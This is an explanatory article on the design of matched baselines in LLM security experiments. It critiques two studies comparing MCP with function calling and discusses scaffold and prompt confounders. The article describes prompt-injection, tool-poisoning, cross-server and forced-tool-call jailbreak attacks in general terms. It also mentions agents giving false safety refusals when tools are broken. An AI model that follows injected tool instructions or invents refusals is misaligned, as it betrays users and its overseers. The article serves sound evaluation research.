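# Matched baselines in LLM security experiments: separating the effect of an agent architecture from latency, prompts and payloads

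## What a matched baseline is for

In security research on large language models (LLMs), a matched baseline is a control condition that is identical to the condition under test except for the one feature whose effect the researchers want to measure. Here that feature is an agent architecture, the software through which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Researchers attack a model inside the architecture (the architecture arm) and the same model without it (the direct-call arm), then attribute the difference in results to the architecture. The less closely the arms match, the less reliable that inference is. For example, two published comparisons of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, with plainer tool use came to opposite conclusions about which is easier to attack.

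### From a model call to an agent

In a plain model call, an application sends text to a model and the model returns text. The input usually consists of a system prompt, in which the developer sets out a role and some rules, and a user message with the request. Any information the model needs about earlier steps must be included in the current input.

A model that only returns text cannot look up a bank balance or send an email. The usual remedy is function calling, in which the application holds the tool definitions and runs the calls itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the process. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model can then answer with a tool call, a structured reply that names a tool and fills in the arguments (the weather tool, say, with "Paris" as the location). The application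 runs the code, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. According to the guide, OpenAI inserts the function definitions into the system message, so two experimental arms with differently worded tool descriptions have different prompts.

An application that repeats this cycle until the task is done is running an agent loop. *ReAct*, a 2023 method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, is now a standard agent loop, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of such loops. The code and internal prompts around the model make up the scaffold, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning.

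Much of an agent's architecture, or scaffold, is additional prompt text. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five common components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In that study, planning is an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, structured reasoning is a set of formatting instructions, and reflection is a self-evaluation prompt after each step. Scaffolds also differ in the tools and history they give the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, counts no tools in one agent (Aider) and 35 in another (SWE-agent), and contrasts an agent that passes the model its full history with one that condenses it.

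The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises the link between an AI application and its tools. Its documentation distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host with three servers runs three clients. The transport for messages is standard input and output if the server is on the same machine, and HTTP if it is remote.

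1. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model.
2. The model produces a tool call, just as it would in function calling.
3. The host intercepts the call and routes it through the right client to the right server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host adds to the conversation.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history and does not send all of it to the server. So in an ordinary tool call, the main difference from function calling is that a separate program lists and runs the tools.

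MCP also changes between versions. Through the November 2025 version, a client using the HTTP transport opened a session with a handshake and sometimes had to attach a session identifier to every later request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July 28, 2026 version removes both the handshake and the session. It also deprecates sampling, a feature that lets a server request a completion of its own prompt from the host's model (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The two comparisons of MCP with function calling tested earlier versions, so their results may not hold for this one.

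### What counts as a successful attack

The harmful text in a test case is its payload. In the simplest test, the payload is a harmful request from the user. Agents also read text that other people wrote, so the payload can also be in that text. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack whose payload is inside a tool's output. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to transfer money.

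The same authors write the workflow that function calling and MCP share as a formula:

R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O)

Here S is the system prompt, U the user's prompt and T the set of available tools. The reasoning step r picks a tool and its parameters, the tool produces the output O, and the synthesis step ρ turns all of this into the response R. A direct harmful request enters through U, and an indirect injection enters through O. The formula can also be used to check whether two arms are comparable, because a difference in S, T or O can change R whatever protocol carries the messages.

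Two rates summarise the results. The refusal rate is the share of test cases in which the model declines the harmful request, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two need not add up to 100%, because an attack can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. Gasmi and colleagues use both rates to separate attacks that the model detects from attacks that fail on "implementation barriers", where ASR and refusal rate are both low.

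Attacks can fail even when the agent never refuses. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that act in the physical world. No model declined a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode, yet ASR ranged from 72.22% to 94.29%, so between about 6% and 28% of attacks failed without a refusal, depending on the model and its settings. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), strict scoring counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack even when the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted. The same paper reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt, but this is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because the inspected traces often showed the agent putting off financial actions when details were incomplete. A prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act reduced this inaction.

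Some refusals are not defences. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, classifies why an agent stops work. The agent may have recognised the injection, but it may also lack a privilege, have hit a genuine shell error, or have believed a fake business rule or error message that the attacker planted. If the attacker's aim was to stop the work, an agent that "refuses" because of the fake rule has let the attack succeed. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) audits refusals that cite safety when the actual cause is a broken tool. It gave agents 30 harmless requests and silently replaced the tools' results with empty or incomplete ones. An architecture with more components can break in more ways, so errors of this sort can easily be concentrated in one arm of an experiment.

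### The causal question

Number the test cases i = 1, …, n. Let Y_i(A) be the outcome of case i in the architecture arm and Y_i(D) its outcome in the direct-call arm. For refusals, Y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not; for attacks, Y is 1 if the attack succeeds. The quantity of interest is the mean difference over the cases:

τ = (1/n) Σ [Y_i(A) − Y_i(D)]

A negative τ for refusals means the architecture makes the model refuse less often, and a positive τ for attack success means it makes the model easier to attack.

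This is the notation of potential outcomes, which statisticians developed for problems such as drug trials, and there it comes with a well-known frustration: a patient either takes the drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes always stays unknown. LLM experiments are luckier. A researcher can start the model afresh and run the same case again under the other condition. (Each run is still only one draw from a random process, and the model's provider may change something between the runs, so the luck has limits.)

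The estimate can be biased by a confounder, which is anything besides the architecture that differs between the arms and affects the outcome. In an invented example of confounding, a researcher tests 100 harmful requests in each arm. For the direct-call arm, the researcher writes a short system prompt that includes "decline requests that could cause harm". The architecture arm uses an off-the-shelf MCP host with its own prompt, "finish the task with the tools available and do not ask for clarification". The model refuses 60 requests in the direct-call arm and 45 in the architecture arm, and the researcher reports that MCP lowers refusals by 15 percentage points.

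Now let someone run the two combinations that the researcher skipped, and let the refusals come out like this:

| System prompt | Direct-call arm | Architecture arm |
|---|---|---|
| "Decline requests that could cause harm" | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| "Finish the task … do not ask for clarification" | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Within each row, the protocol makes no difference. The whole gap comes from the change in prompt between rows. The original experiment compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, which changed the prompt and the protocol together, so its two results could not show which one caused the gap.

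A line or two of prompt could plausibly shift the attack success rate (ASR) by 15 points. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested attacks in which one compromised MCP server misuses the tools of another. They kept MCP in place and added one sentence to the system prompt, an instruction never to pass data between tool servers without the user's explicit confirmation. ASR fell from 61.3% to 47.2%.

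### Protocol effect and package effect

The invented researcher measured a real drop of 15 refusals with the off-the-shelf host, and a company thinking of installing that host should care about it. The researcher's mistake was to attribute the drop to MCP.

Studies often mix two effects. The protocol effect is the change in outcomes when only the protocol changes and prompts, tools, payloads and delays are equal in both arms. The package effect is the change when a whole implementation, including its prompts, defaults and delays, replaces the direct call. In the example, the protocol effect on refusals is zero and the package effect is minus 15 points. People who maintain the standard need the protocol effect to judge whether revising the standard could help. The package effect is more useful to a buyer, but it applies to one product in one configuration and is weak evidence about other hosts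 that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the protocol's documentation, MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs", so whoever builds the host chooses the system prompt and how to handle context.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is unusually clear that it measures a package effect. It tested the same model on the same benchmark items with and without a scaffold, holding the call settings fixed. It describes the result as the causal effect of a specific scaffold as implemented, including its internal prompts, and acknowledges that it cannot separate out the architecture's contribution. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes a similar distinction for capability tests. Comparing models requires a fixed or equivalent scaffold, whereas in a comparison of complete agent systems each system may keep its own.

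Deciding whether to equalise delay is harder than deciding whether to equalise the system prompt. MCP causes some of the delay itself, because a trip to a separate server takes time. Equalising the delay therefore removes a (probably small) part of MCP's effect, but leaving it in mixes that effect with the speed of one particular server. Either choice is defensible if the researchers say which question they are answering.

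Complete matching also shows where a protocol effect could come from. If both arms give the model the same system prompt, tool definitions and tool outputs, word for word and in the same order, the transport can affect the model's answer only through timing. Any other protocol effect on the model has to come from something that MCP adds to the input or lets a server do. One example is sampling, which has no counterpart in a direct call. An attack that works through sampling therefore has no Y_i(D), so there is no difference to compute. Such attacks can show that MCP creates a new attack route, but researchers should report them separately from the cases that exist in both arms.

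### Why the same cases go into both arms

Test cases differ widely in difficulty. Suppose a model refuses every blatant request and no subtle one, whatever the architecture. If 60 of the 100 cases in the direct-call arm are blatant, and 45 of the 100 different cases in the architecture arm are, the refusal rates will differ by 15 percentage points even though the architecture has no effect. Random assignment would balance the arms on average, but any single experiment could still have an uneven split.

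Running every case in both arms removes the problem. Each case then gives a pair of outcomes, Y_i(A) and Y_i(D). The case's difficulty contributes equally to both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example of the blatant and subtle requests, every difference is zero.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With separate sets of n cases, the variance of the estimated difference is (σ_A² + σ_D²)/n, where σ_A² and σ_D² are the variances of the outcomes in the two arms. With pairs, it is (σ_A² + σ_D² − 2·Cov)/n. The covariance, Cov, is positive when cases that lead to a refusal in one arm tend to lead to one in the other, as one would expect if a case's difficulty affects the outcome.

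Take the 60 and 45 refusals again, and suppose this time that the same 100 cases went into both arms:

| | Refusal in architecture arm | No refusal in architecture arm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in direct-call arm | 42 | 18 |
| No refusal in direct-call arm | 3 | 37 |

The 42 and 37 cases came out the same way in both arms and add nothing to the difference. The other 21 are the discordant pairs, with b = 18 refusals in the direct-call arm only and c = 3 in the architecture arm only. The estimate is still (c − b)/n = −15 points, but its standard error is about 4.3 points, against 7.0 if the two rates had come from separate sets of cases. McNemar's test uses the discordant pairs to test whether they split evenly between the two directions.

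Pairing does not remove confounders, though. If the researcher with the two system prompts had used the same 100 requests in both arms, the spurious gap would have remained, with a smaller standard error.

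## Two comparisons of MCP with function calling, and why they disagree

Two research groups have attacked the same models through MCP and through ordinary function calling and published the attack success rate (ASR) for each. In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot reported that MCP doubled the ASR, from 26.4% to 52.8%. Six months earlier, Gasmi and colleagues had reported a higher ASR for function calling (73.5%) than for MCP (62.59%). Both groups say that they matched the two setups. Their results differ mostly because they counted different attacks. Both found a higher ASR with MCP for attacks aimed at the model itself, but neither experiment is controlled well enough to show that the protocol is the cause.

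### MCP worse by 17 to 42 points

The attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment controls one MCP server, or can plant text in the documents and web pages that a server retrieves, but cannot change the model or the host's code. The researchers took tool functions from existing prompt-injection benchmarks and wrapped them in MCP servers. In the direct-call arm, the application calls equivalent functions without MCP. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

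Of the 847 test cases, 312 are adapted from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections hidden in tool outputs, and 398 from AgentDojo, which has multi-step attacks. The other 137 are new cases designed to exploit features of MCP.

The paper lists four controls: the tools do the same thing in both arms, the payloads are the same, the prompting strategy is constant, and the direct-call arm has a simulated network delay to match MCP's. These are sensible controls, but the first three get only one line each. The paper does not include the system prompts or tool definitions, or show how tool output was presented to the model in each arm, so readers cannot check the matching.

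| Attack type | Direct-call arm | MCP arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection through a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | +16.6 pp |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | +23.7 pp |
| Cross-server propagation | 19.7% | 61.3% | +41.6 pp |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | +26.4 pp |

A resource is a file or database record that an MCP server offers as data. Cross-server propagation is the misuse of one server's tools by another, compromised server. (The authors also tested injection through sampling, which has no counterpart in the direct-call arm.)

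In the abstract, the authors say that MCP raises attack success by "23–41%". That range matches only the gaps in the second and third rows of the table, with the decimals cut off. The smallest gap in the table is 16.6 points. The range doesn't match the relative increases either, which are 53%, 83% and 211%. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the increase at 7 to 15 points, but they get that figure by comparing their MCP results with scores from earlier benchmark papers, which is not a matched comparison.

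The overall row has a problem too. The plain average of the three rows matches the reported 26.4% for the direct-call arm, but for MCP it is 53.7%, not the reported 52.8%. Weighting the rows by their number of cases doesn't explain this, because no single set of weights gives both reported totals. Any mix that gives 26.4% for the direct-call arm contains enough cross-server cases to put the MCP arm at 53.4% or more, and counting the sampling attacks, which succeeded 67.2% of the time, would push it higher. So either the two arms had different mixes of attacks or someone made a mistake. The discrepancy is under one point and hardly changes the result, but it is a reason to rely on the rows rather than the total.

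Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives the same three rows for the same 847 scenarios. It reports an MCP average of 53.7% and a range of 16.6 to 41.6 points, which agrees with the table. Maloyan also limits the claim to the agent implementations, tool scenarios and MCP configurations he studied, whereas the earlier paper called the weaknesses "architectural rather than implementation-specific". By then, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) had already cited the old range as evidence that MCP integrations are "23–41% more susceptible".

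Maloyan and Namiot leave out several things that a reader needs in order to judge the table:

- confidence intervals, and the number of cases behind each row
- how many times they ran each case, and at what temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is)
- who or what decided that an attack had succeeded, and by what rule
- results for each model, except on the sampling attacks.

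The missing scoring rule is probably a bigger concern than chance. Even if the first row rested on only 100 separate cases in each arm, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, less than half the observed gap of 16.6. But if the judge was stricter in one arm than in the other, that would create a gap that adding more cases could not remove.

### Function calling worse by 11 points

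Gasmi and colleagues built agents for finance and healthcare in both architectures and tested 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7. They accessed the models through Azure and AWS.

Their attacks come in three levels of complexity. Simple attacks (40%) use one technique at one point, for example adding a parameter to a bank transfer that overrides the limit. Composed attacks (30%) use one technique to make another possible. For example, a prompt injection gets the agent to disable input validation, so altered parameters get through. Chained attacks (30%) follow the agent's workflow over several stages, and each stage can start only if the previous one succeeded. The team generated some scenarios systematically, one attack surface at a time, and had three language models invent others. Security researchers checked and improved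 30% of the generated scenarios.

The earlier study documents its procedure much better than the later one. The team ran each scenario three times, in random order, with the same payloads and timing in both arms. The positive controls were configurations with known vulnerabilities, where attacks should succeed, and the negative controls were well-secured configurations, where attacks should fail. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers without being told which architecture had produced them.

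Ahmed and Abbas (2026) show in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* why it is worth blinding the judge to the experimental condition. They audited an earlier MCP experiment of their own and found that the grading code could record a successful attack only in the condition with poisoned tool descriptions. It counted identical behaviour in the clean condition as harmless. When they regraded the runs without the condition labels, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be authorised, harmless behaviour, and only four cases of real misbehaviour remained.

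Gasmi and colleagues split their results by the target of the attack:

| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP | MCP minus function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 59% | 68.28% | +9.28 pp |
| The surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% | −30.98 pp |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% | −10.91 pp |

Attacks on the model are prompt injections, either direct or hidden in a tool's output. Attacks on the software include sending malformed JSON (the text format of tool calls), intercepting messages, and adding a malicious tool to the agent's list. MCP's overall advantage comes entirely from the software attacks.

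The paper attributes that advantage to MCP's separation of client and server. In function calling, an attacker who intercepts the call to the model's API can change the list of tools directly, whereas under MCP the attacker has to compromise a server. This explanation is only partly convincing, because an MCP host also has to give the model its tool definitions. If the model runs in the cloud, those definitions travel over the provider's API just as they do in function calling, and an attacker on that connection could presumably tamper with them in either setup. The 31-point gap may therefore depend on where the researchers put the attacker, as well as on the architecture.

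The reported figures also conflict. For simple attacks, one passage gives 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, while another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, so MCP has the higher rate in the first passage and the lower rate in the second. The overall rate of 73.5% for function calling is hard to reconstruct from the three levels of complexity. If simple attacks succeed in 56% of cases and composed attacks in 70%, chained attacks would have to succeed in about 100%, but the reported peak is 91–96%. The overall rates are probably averages of two equally weighted categories, because a plain average of the two rows in the table gives 73.5% for function calling and 62.6% for MCP. The paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals.

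### How the attack mix sets the sign

An overall ASR is a weighted average, and the weights are the shares of the different attacks in the test set. If both arms have the same mix, the overall difference between them is

Δ = Σ w_k · d_k

where w_k is the share of attack type k and d_k is the difference in ASR between the arms for that type. The d_k are measurements. The w_k are a choice that the researchers make when they put the test set together, and in most cases nothing in the world dictates it.

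With the rates of Gasmi and colleagues, let w be the share of attacks aimed at the model. Then

Δ = 9.28w − 30.98(1 − w) = 40.26w − 30.98

which is zero when w is about 0.77. The next table keeps their measured rates and changes only the mix.

| Share of attacks aimed at the model | Function calling | MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.7% | 59.8% | −20.9 pp |
| 50% (close to the reported totals) | 73.5% | 62.6% | −10.9 pp |
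| 77% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 0.0 pp |
| 90% | 61.9% | 67.2% | +5.3 pp |
| 100% | 59.0% | 68.3% | +9.3 pp |

The same experiment could have had the headline that MCP is 21 points safer, or 9 points more dangerous, or no different.

The mix can reverse the sign only when the d_k have different signs. In Maloyan and Namiot's table all three are positive, so changing the mix can move the overall difference anywhere between 16.6 and 41.6 points but can't make it negative. (This holds only while both arms share one mix.)

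All three attack types in the later study reach the model as text, which corresponds roughly to w = 1. At w = 1, the figures of Gasmi and colleagues also show MCP doing worse, so the two studies agree on the sign. The gap is 9.3 points in their study and averages 27.3 in the later one. Cross-server attacks, which Gasmi and colleagues do not report as a category, explain some of this difference, but without them the later study's average is still about 20 points, roughly twice as large.

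Someone choosing an architecture should apply their own weights to the rates for each type of attack. A company whose assistant reads email from strangers, and whose network traffic is well protected, mostly faces attacks on the model. For that company, the first row of the earlier study is informative but the total is not. If attackers can already intercept the company's API calls, the second row matters more, though the doubt about the attacker's position still applies.

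### Is the protocol responsible?

Even if two studies find effects in the same direction, both could have made the same mistake. If the model received identical text in both arms, the transport could affect its answer only through timing, which Maloyan and Namiot say they matched. A gap of 17 to 42 points therefore suggests that either the text differed in a way they do not describe or the scoring differed.

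The cross-server result is the hardest to explain. The paper attributes it to MCP's lack of isolation between servers. One server's output enters the shared context and can influence calls to another. But function calling has no isolation by default either. If an application gives the model an email tool and a database tool, the outputs of both go into one conversation, and a poisoned email can include an instruction to query the database. By the paper's explanation, the direct-call arm should also have been vulnerable, yet the attack succeeded only 19.7% of the time there.

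One possible explanation is the number of servers. In a separate test within MCP, ASR rose from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five, with one server compromised in each case. That 30.5-point increase, with no change of protocol, is larger than the average gap between the two arms. The paper does not report a direct-call arm with a similar increase in tool sources. If the MCP arm had more tools, or text from more places, some of the 41.6 points could come from that.

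The smaller gap that Gasmi and colleagues found has a similar problem. Their function-calling agents on Azure had no access to the system prompt, so attackers could not target it. Attacks on the model succeeded 55.42% of the time on Azure and 63% on AWS. This 7.6-point difference within function calling is nearly as large as the 9.28-point gap between function calling and MCP. MCP's rate is only 5.3 points higher than the AWS rate, though this comparison is rough because the two clouds probably hosted different models. The team also used the default configuration that the documentation recommends for each architecture, which is realistic but makes the result closer to the effect of the whole package than to the effect of the protocol alone.

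A matched experiment from outside security shows how much the text can affect a model's behavior. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) defined one set of actions and presented it to models in two ways, as MCP-style tools with structured arguments or as commands to type on a command line. The same program checked and executed the model's choices in both cases, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the actions looked to the model, how it had to write them, and how the feedback was worded.

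Across six models and three environments, the differences were large, and whether MCP-style tools or commands scored higher depended on the model and the task. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP-style tools and 56.7 with commands on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 64.4 with MCP-style tools and 59.5 with commands.

That experiment measured task success, not resistance to attack, and function calling resembles MCP more closely than a command line does. A host that copies its tool definitions unchanged into a function-calling request should produce a much smaller effect, possibly none. But the study showed that changing how tools are presented can shift behaviour by more than 30 points even when the tools stay the same. The first of Maloyan and Namiot's four controls, "Tool semantics identical", does not rule out such a shift.

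### Later evidence

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, and nobody appears to have repeated either comparison on newer ones. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which analyses 24 disclosed flaws in MCP software, still lists a comparison with function calling as future work. According to that paper, it is not yet known whether the pattern of flaws is specific to MCP or common to all tool protocols.

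The closest thing to a new test is a small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026). It compared ordinary JSON tool calls with "code mode", in which the model calls tools by writing code. The pilot used one agent and six tasks, with 108 runs for each configuration. Injections through tool results succeeded in 16 runs with JSON calls (14.8%) and 10 with code mode (9.3%). The paper describes this difference as within noise.

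In a third configuration, a separate program picked a few relevant tools for each task, and no attack succeeded. The agent saw only about 2.4 tools on average, so the tool the attacker needed was usually missing, and the author doesn't credit the model with the result. In a comparison of architectures, the same effect could make the arm that exposes fewer tools look safer.

Both comparisons have another weakness because "MCP" is not a single condition, as newer work on MCP alone shows. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 attacks 15 times each on three MCP hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. Prompt injection never succeeded on Claude Desktop and always succeeded on Cursor. The hosts ran different models or settings, so this difference can't be attributed to the host software alone. The study also had no direct-call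 arm.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) covers seven MCP clients and a different attack, tool poisoning, in which the attacker writes instructions into a tool's description. It reports the same two extremes, 0% and 100%, for the same two products. Because results vary this much among products that all use MCP, the choice of host could easily have a larger effect than a gap of 9 or even 42 points between one MCP arm and one direct-call arm.

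Connecting an agent to MCP also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of the cost of MCP and command-line tools, only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. Researchers need a log of the actual calls to know which interface a run tested.

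## Building the direct-call arm: model, tools and prompts

A good way to build a direct-call arm is to start with the architecture arm and remove the framework. Any agent framework sends requests to a model's API, and those requests contain nearly everything that reaches the model, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation so far, and settings such as temperature. Researchers can record these requests, write a plain script that sends the same ones without the framework, and compare the two sets of records line by line. They then have to decide whether each difference is part of the architecture or a confounder.

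Many studies build the two arms separately and then list what they have in common. Maloyan and Namiot, for example, list four controls for their MCP experiment. A reader can't tell from such a list whether the arms also differed in some way the researchers overlooked.

### A worked case with six models and three scaffolds

David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* makes a useful worked case because he published a log of where the experiment departed from the plan he had registered in advance. He gave 2,617 test items to six models, one each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick), DeepSeek (V3.2) and Mistral (Large 2). Each model was to answer every item in four conditions:

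- **Direct call.** One API call, with the benchmark's instructions as the system prompt and the item as the user message.
- **ReAct.** A loop of reasoning and acting with up to five iterations and three simple tools (a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad).
- **Multi-agent.** The model answers, a second copy of it with a different system prompt criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise once.
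- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the item into sub-questions, answers each one separately, and combines the answers.

The items come from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. No attacker is involved, so the results show how scaffolds affect measured safety, not how they affect attack success. After exclusions, 60,112 scored outputs remained.

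| Condition | Safe outputs | Difference from direct call | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 pp | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 pp | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 pp | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The map-reduce result needs care, because that scaffold usually dropped the answer options of multiple-choice questions before the sub-questions reached the model.

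The ReAct result, a difference of less than one point, is also weak evidence about agents that work through many steps. The scaffold called the model a second time only if its first response included a tool call, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 records with the relevant data (24%). In the rest, the ReAct arm was a single call with a longer system prompt.

### Settings to equalise, and how to check them

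| Setting | What to make equal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version, not a name such as "latest" | Log the model name that comes back with each response |
| Endpoint | Provider, region and safety filters | Log the endpoint for each call, and count filter blocks separately from refusals |
| Temperature | The value, and the seed where the API accepts one | Read it from the recorded requests, because some models ignore or reject it |
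| Output limit | The maximum tokens per call | Count the responses in each arm that stop at the limit |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions, argument schemas and their order | Compare the recorded requests as text |
| Tool choice | Whether the model may call a tool or must | Read it from the recorded requests |
| Tool behaviour | The code behind each tool, and its starting data | Call each tool in both arms with the same arguments and compare the outputs |
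| System prompt | Every word, including text that the framework adds | Compare the recorded requests as text |
| Steps | The maximum number of model calls | Log the number of calls that each run actually made |

Most of these checks take little effort, and some catch errors that nobody would notice in the results. When Gringras checked which model had produced each output, he found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 of the requests meant for Gemini 3 Pro. These were all of Gemini's sycophancy items, 500 in each of the four conditions. He excluded them, along with 66 GPT-5.2 records whose stored prompt belonged to a different item. Without the check, he would have reported the Gemini results under the wrong model's name, but the comparison between arms would still have been valid because the same model had answered in all four conditions. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in only one arm,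 he would have mistaken the difference between the two models for an effect of the scaffold.

Temperature is easy to equalise unless a model doesn't let users set it. Gringras set it to 0 where he could, but couldn't do so for GPT-5.2. When he reran the main analysis without that model, the map-reduce effect barely changed, from −7.3 to −7.4 points, but the two small effects were no longer statistically significant.

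The output limit caused more trouble. The registered plan allowed 1,024 tokens for a direct call and 2,048 for a scaffolded one, but a configuration error applied 1,024 to every condition. An equal limit can put one arm at a disadvantage, even though the arms look better matched, because a scaffold that requires reasoning before the answer uses more of it. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the limit. On multiple-choice items, the scoring program could not find an answer in 1.0% of Gemini's direct responses and 3.4% of its ReAct responses. Gemini's ReAct effect on those items is −1.6 points if a missing answer counts as unsafe and +0.6 points if those responses are excluded. A better design would set the limit high enough that almost no response reaches it in either arm.

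The endpoint also mattered. Gringras reached Gemini through three services, and 3.0% of multiple-choice responses had no readable answer on OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% on each of Google's two services, Vertex AI and AI Studio. If one arm of an experiment had run mainly through OpenRouter, this difference would have looked like an effect of the architecture. In security tests, the provider's safety filter can also distort the comparison by blocking a request that the model itself would have answered. Researchers can switch some filters off, as Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) did for Gemini in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. If a filter has to stay on, it should at least be the same one in both arms.

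Tool choice can change refusal rates a great deal, though it rarely appears in lists of controls. Many APIs let a developer force the model to call a tool. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested this on a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport. Forcing a tool call cut the refusal rate of Claude 3 Haiku from 83.7% to 63.3% and that of GPT-4o from 48.9% to 40.5%, while that of Mistral Large 2 rose slightly, from 1.1% to 3.4%. *AgentHarm* suggests that a forced call may act as a jailbreak because the response then begins as if the model had already agreed. A framework that forces tool calls by default would therefore look less safe than a direct call that leaves the choice to the model.

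The same benchmark shows how to keep tool behaviour equal. Its tools are small synthetic functions without side effects, so an email that one run sends can't change what the next run finds. Identical tool definitions can still fail on a particular API. Google's API returned an error for functions that take no arguments, so the team left out about 16% of the tasks for Gemini models. If this happens in only one arm, researchers should drop the affected tasks from both.

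The check on steps should cover both the limit and the actual count. Two arms with the same limit of ten calls aren't equal if one usually stops after the first. The actual count partly depends on the architecture, so researchers should report it rather than force it to match.

### Prompt text from the provider and the scaffold

A script doesn't control every word the model receives, even if it sends identical requests. When an application declares tools, the provider turns the definitions into text (OpenAI puts them in the system message) and may add its own instructions on how to format a call. A plain chat arm that declares no tools would lack all this text, which the researcher never sees.

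Researchers can roughly measure the addition by sending the same message with and without the tools and comparing the input token counts, which APIs normally report. If the increase is much larger than the length of the tool definitions, the provider has probably added something else, though the count doesn't reveal the wording. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can print the full prompt and read it.

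To test whether MCP differs from function calling, it is simplest to declare the same tools in both arms through the same API, so that the provider adds the same text to both. If one arm is a chat without tools, only the other arm gets this text, which then has to count as part of the effect of declaring tools.

Researchers also add prompt text for tool use. *AgentHarm*'s default system prompt tells the model to call all necessary tools, to assume that the tools respond immediately, and not to ask the user follow-up questions. *AgentHarm* also adds formatting rules for the Llama models, which often wrote malformed tool calls. These are reasonable choices for an agent benchmark, but someone who adds a chat arm needs to decide which sentences to keep. The instruction not to ask questions makes sense in both arms, but the rules about tool-call syntax don't make sense in an arm without tools.

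The scaffold's own prompts are harder to deal with, because they are often most of what the scaffold consists of. Andriushchenko and colleagues appended different short instructions to their system prompt and left everything else alone:

| Addition to the system prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 85.2% | 1.1% |
| Think step by step | 47.7% | 87.1% | 3.8% |
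| Reason before acting, in the style of ReAct | 61.7% | 93.2% | 10.6% |
| Refuse malicious or illegal requests | 82.6% | 95.1% | 32.7% |

Adding one ReAct-style sentence to the prompt raised refusal rates on harmful requests without a jailbreak by 8 to 13 percentage points. If an experiment compared a ReAct scaffold with a direct call and included that sentence only in the scaffold, it could appear to show that the architecture makes models safer. The same sentence might have had the same effect in the direct call, without an agent loop.

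The direct-call arm should get the scaffold's system prompt if that prompt asks for reasoning, but not if it tells the model how to split up a task and hand over the parts, which would be meaningless in a single call. Copying a prompt into the scaffold can also fail. Gringras tried to use a benchmark's restrictive system prompt inside the Recursive Language Model framework with GPT-5.2, and in all ten test cases the prompt stopped the framework from doing its work. Giving both arms the same instructions had removed the architecture from one of them.

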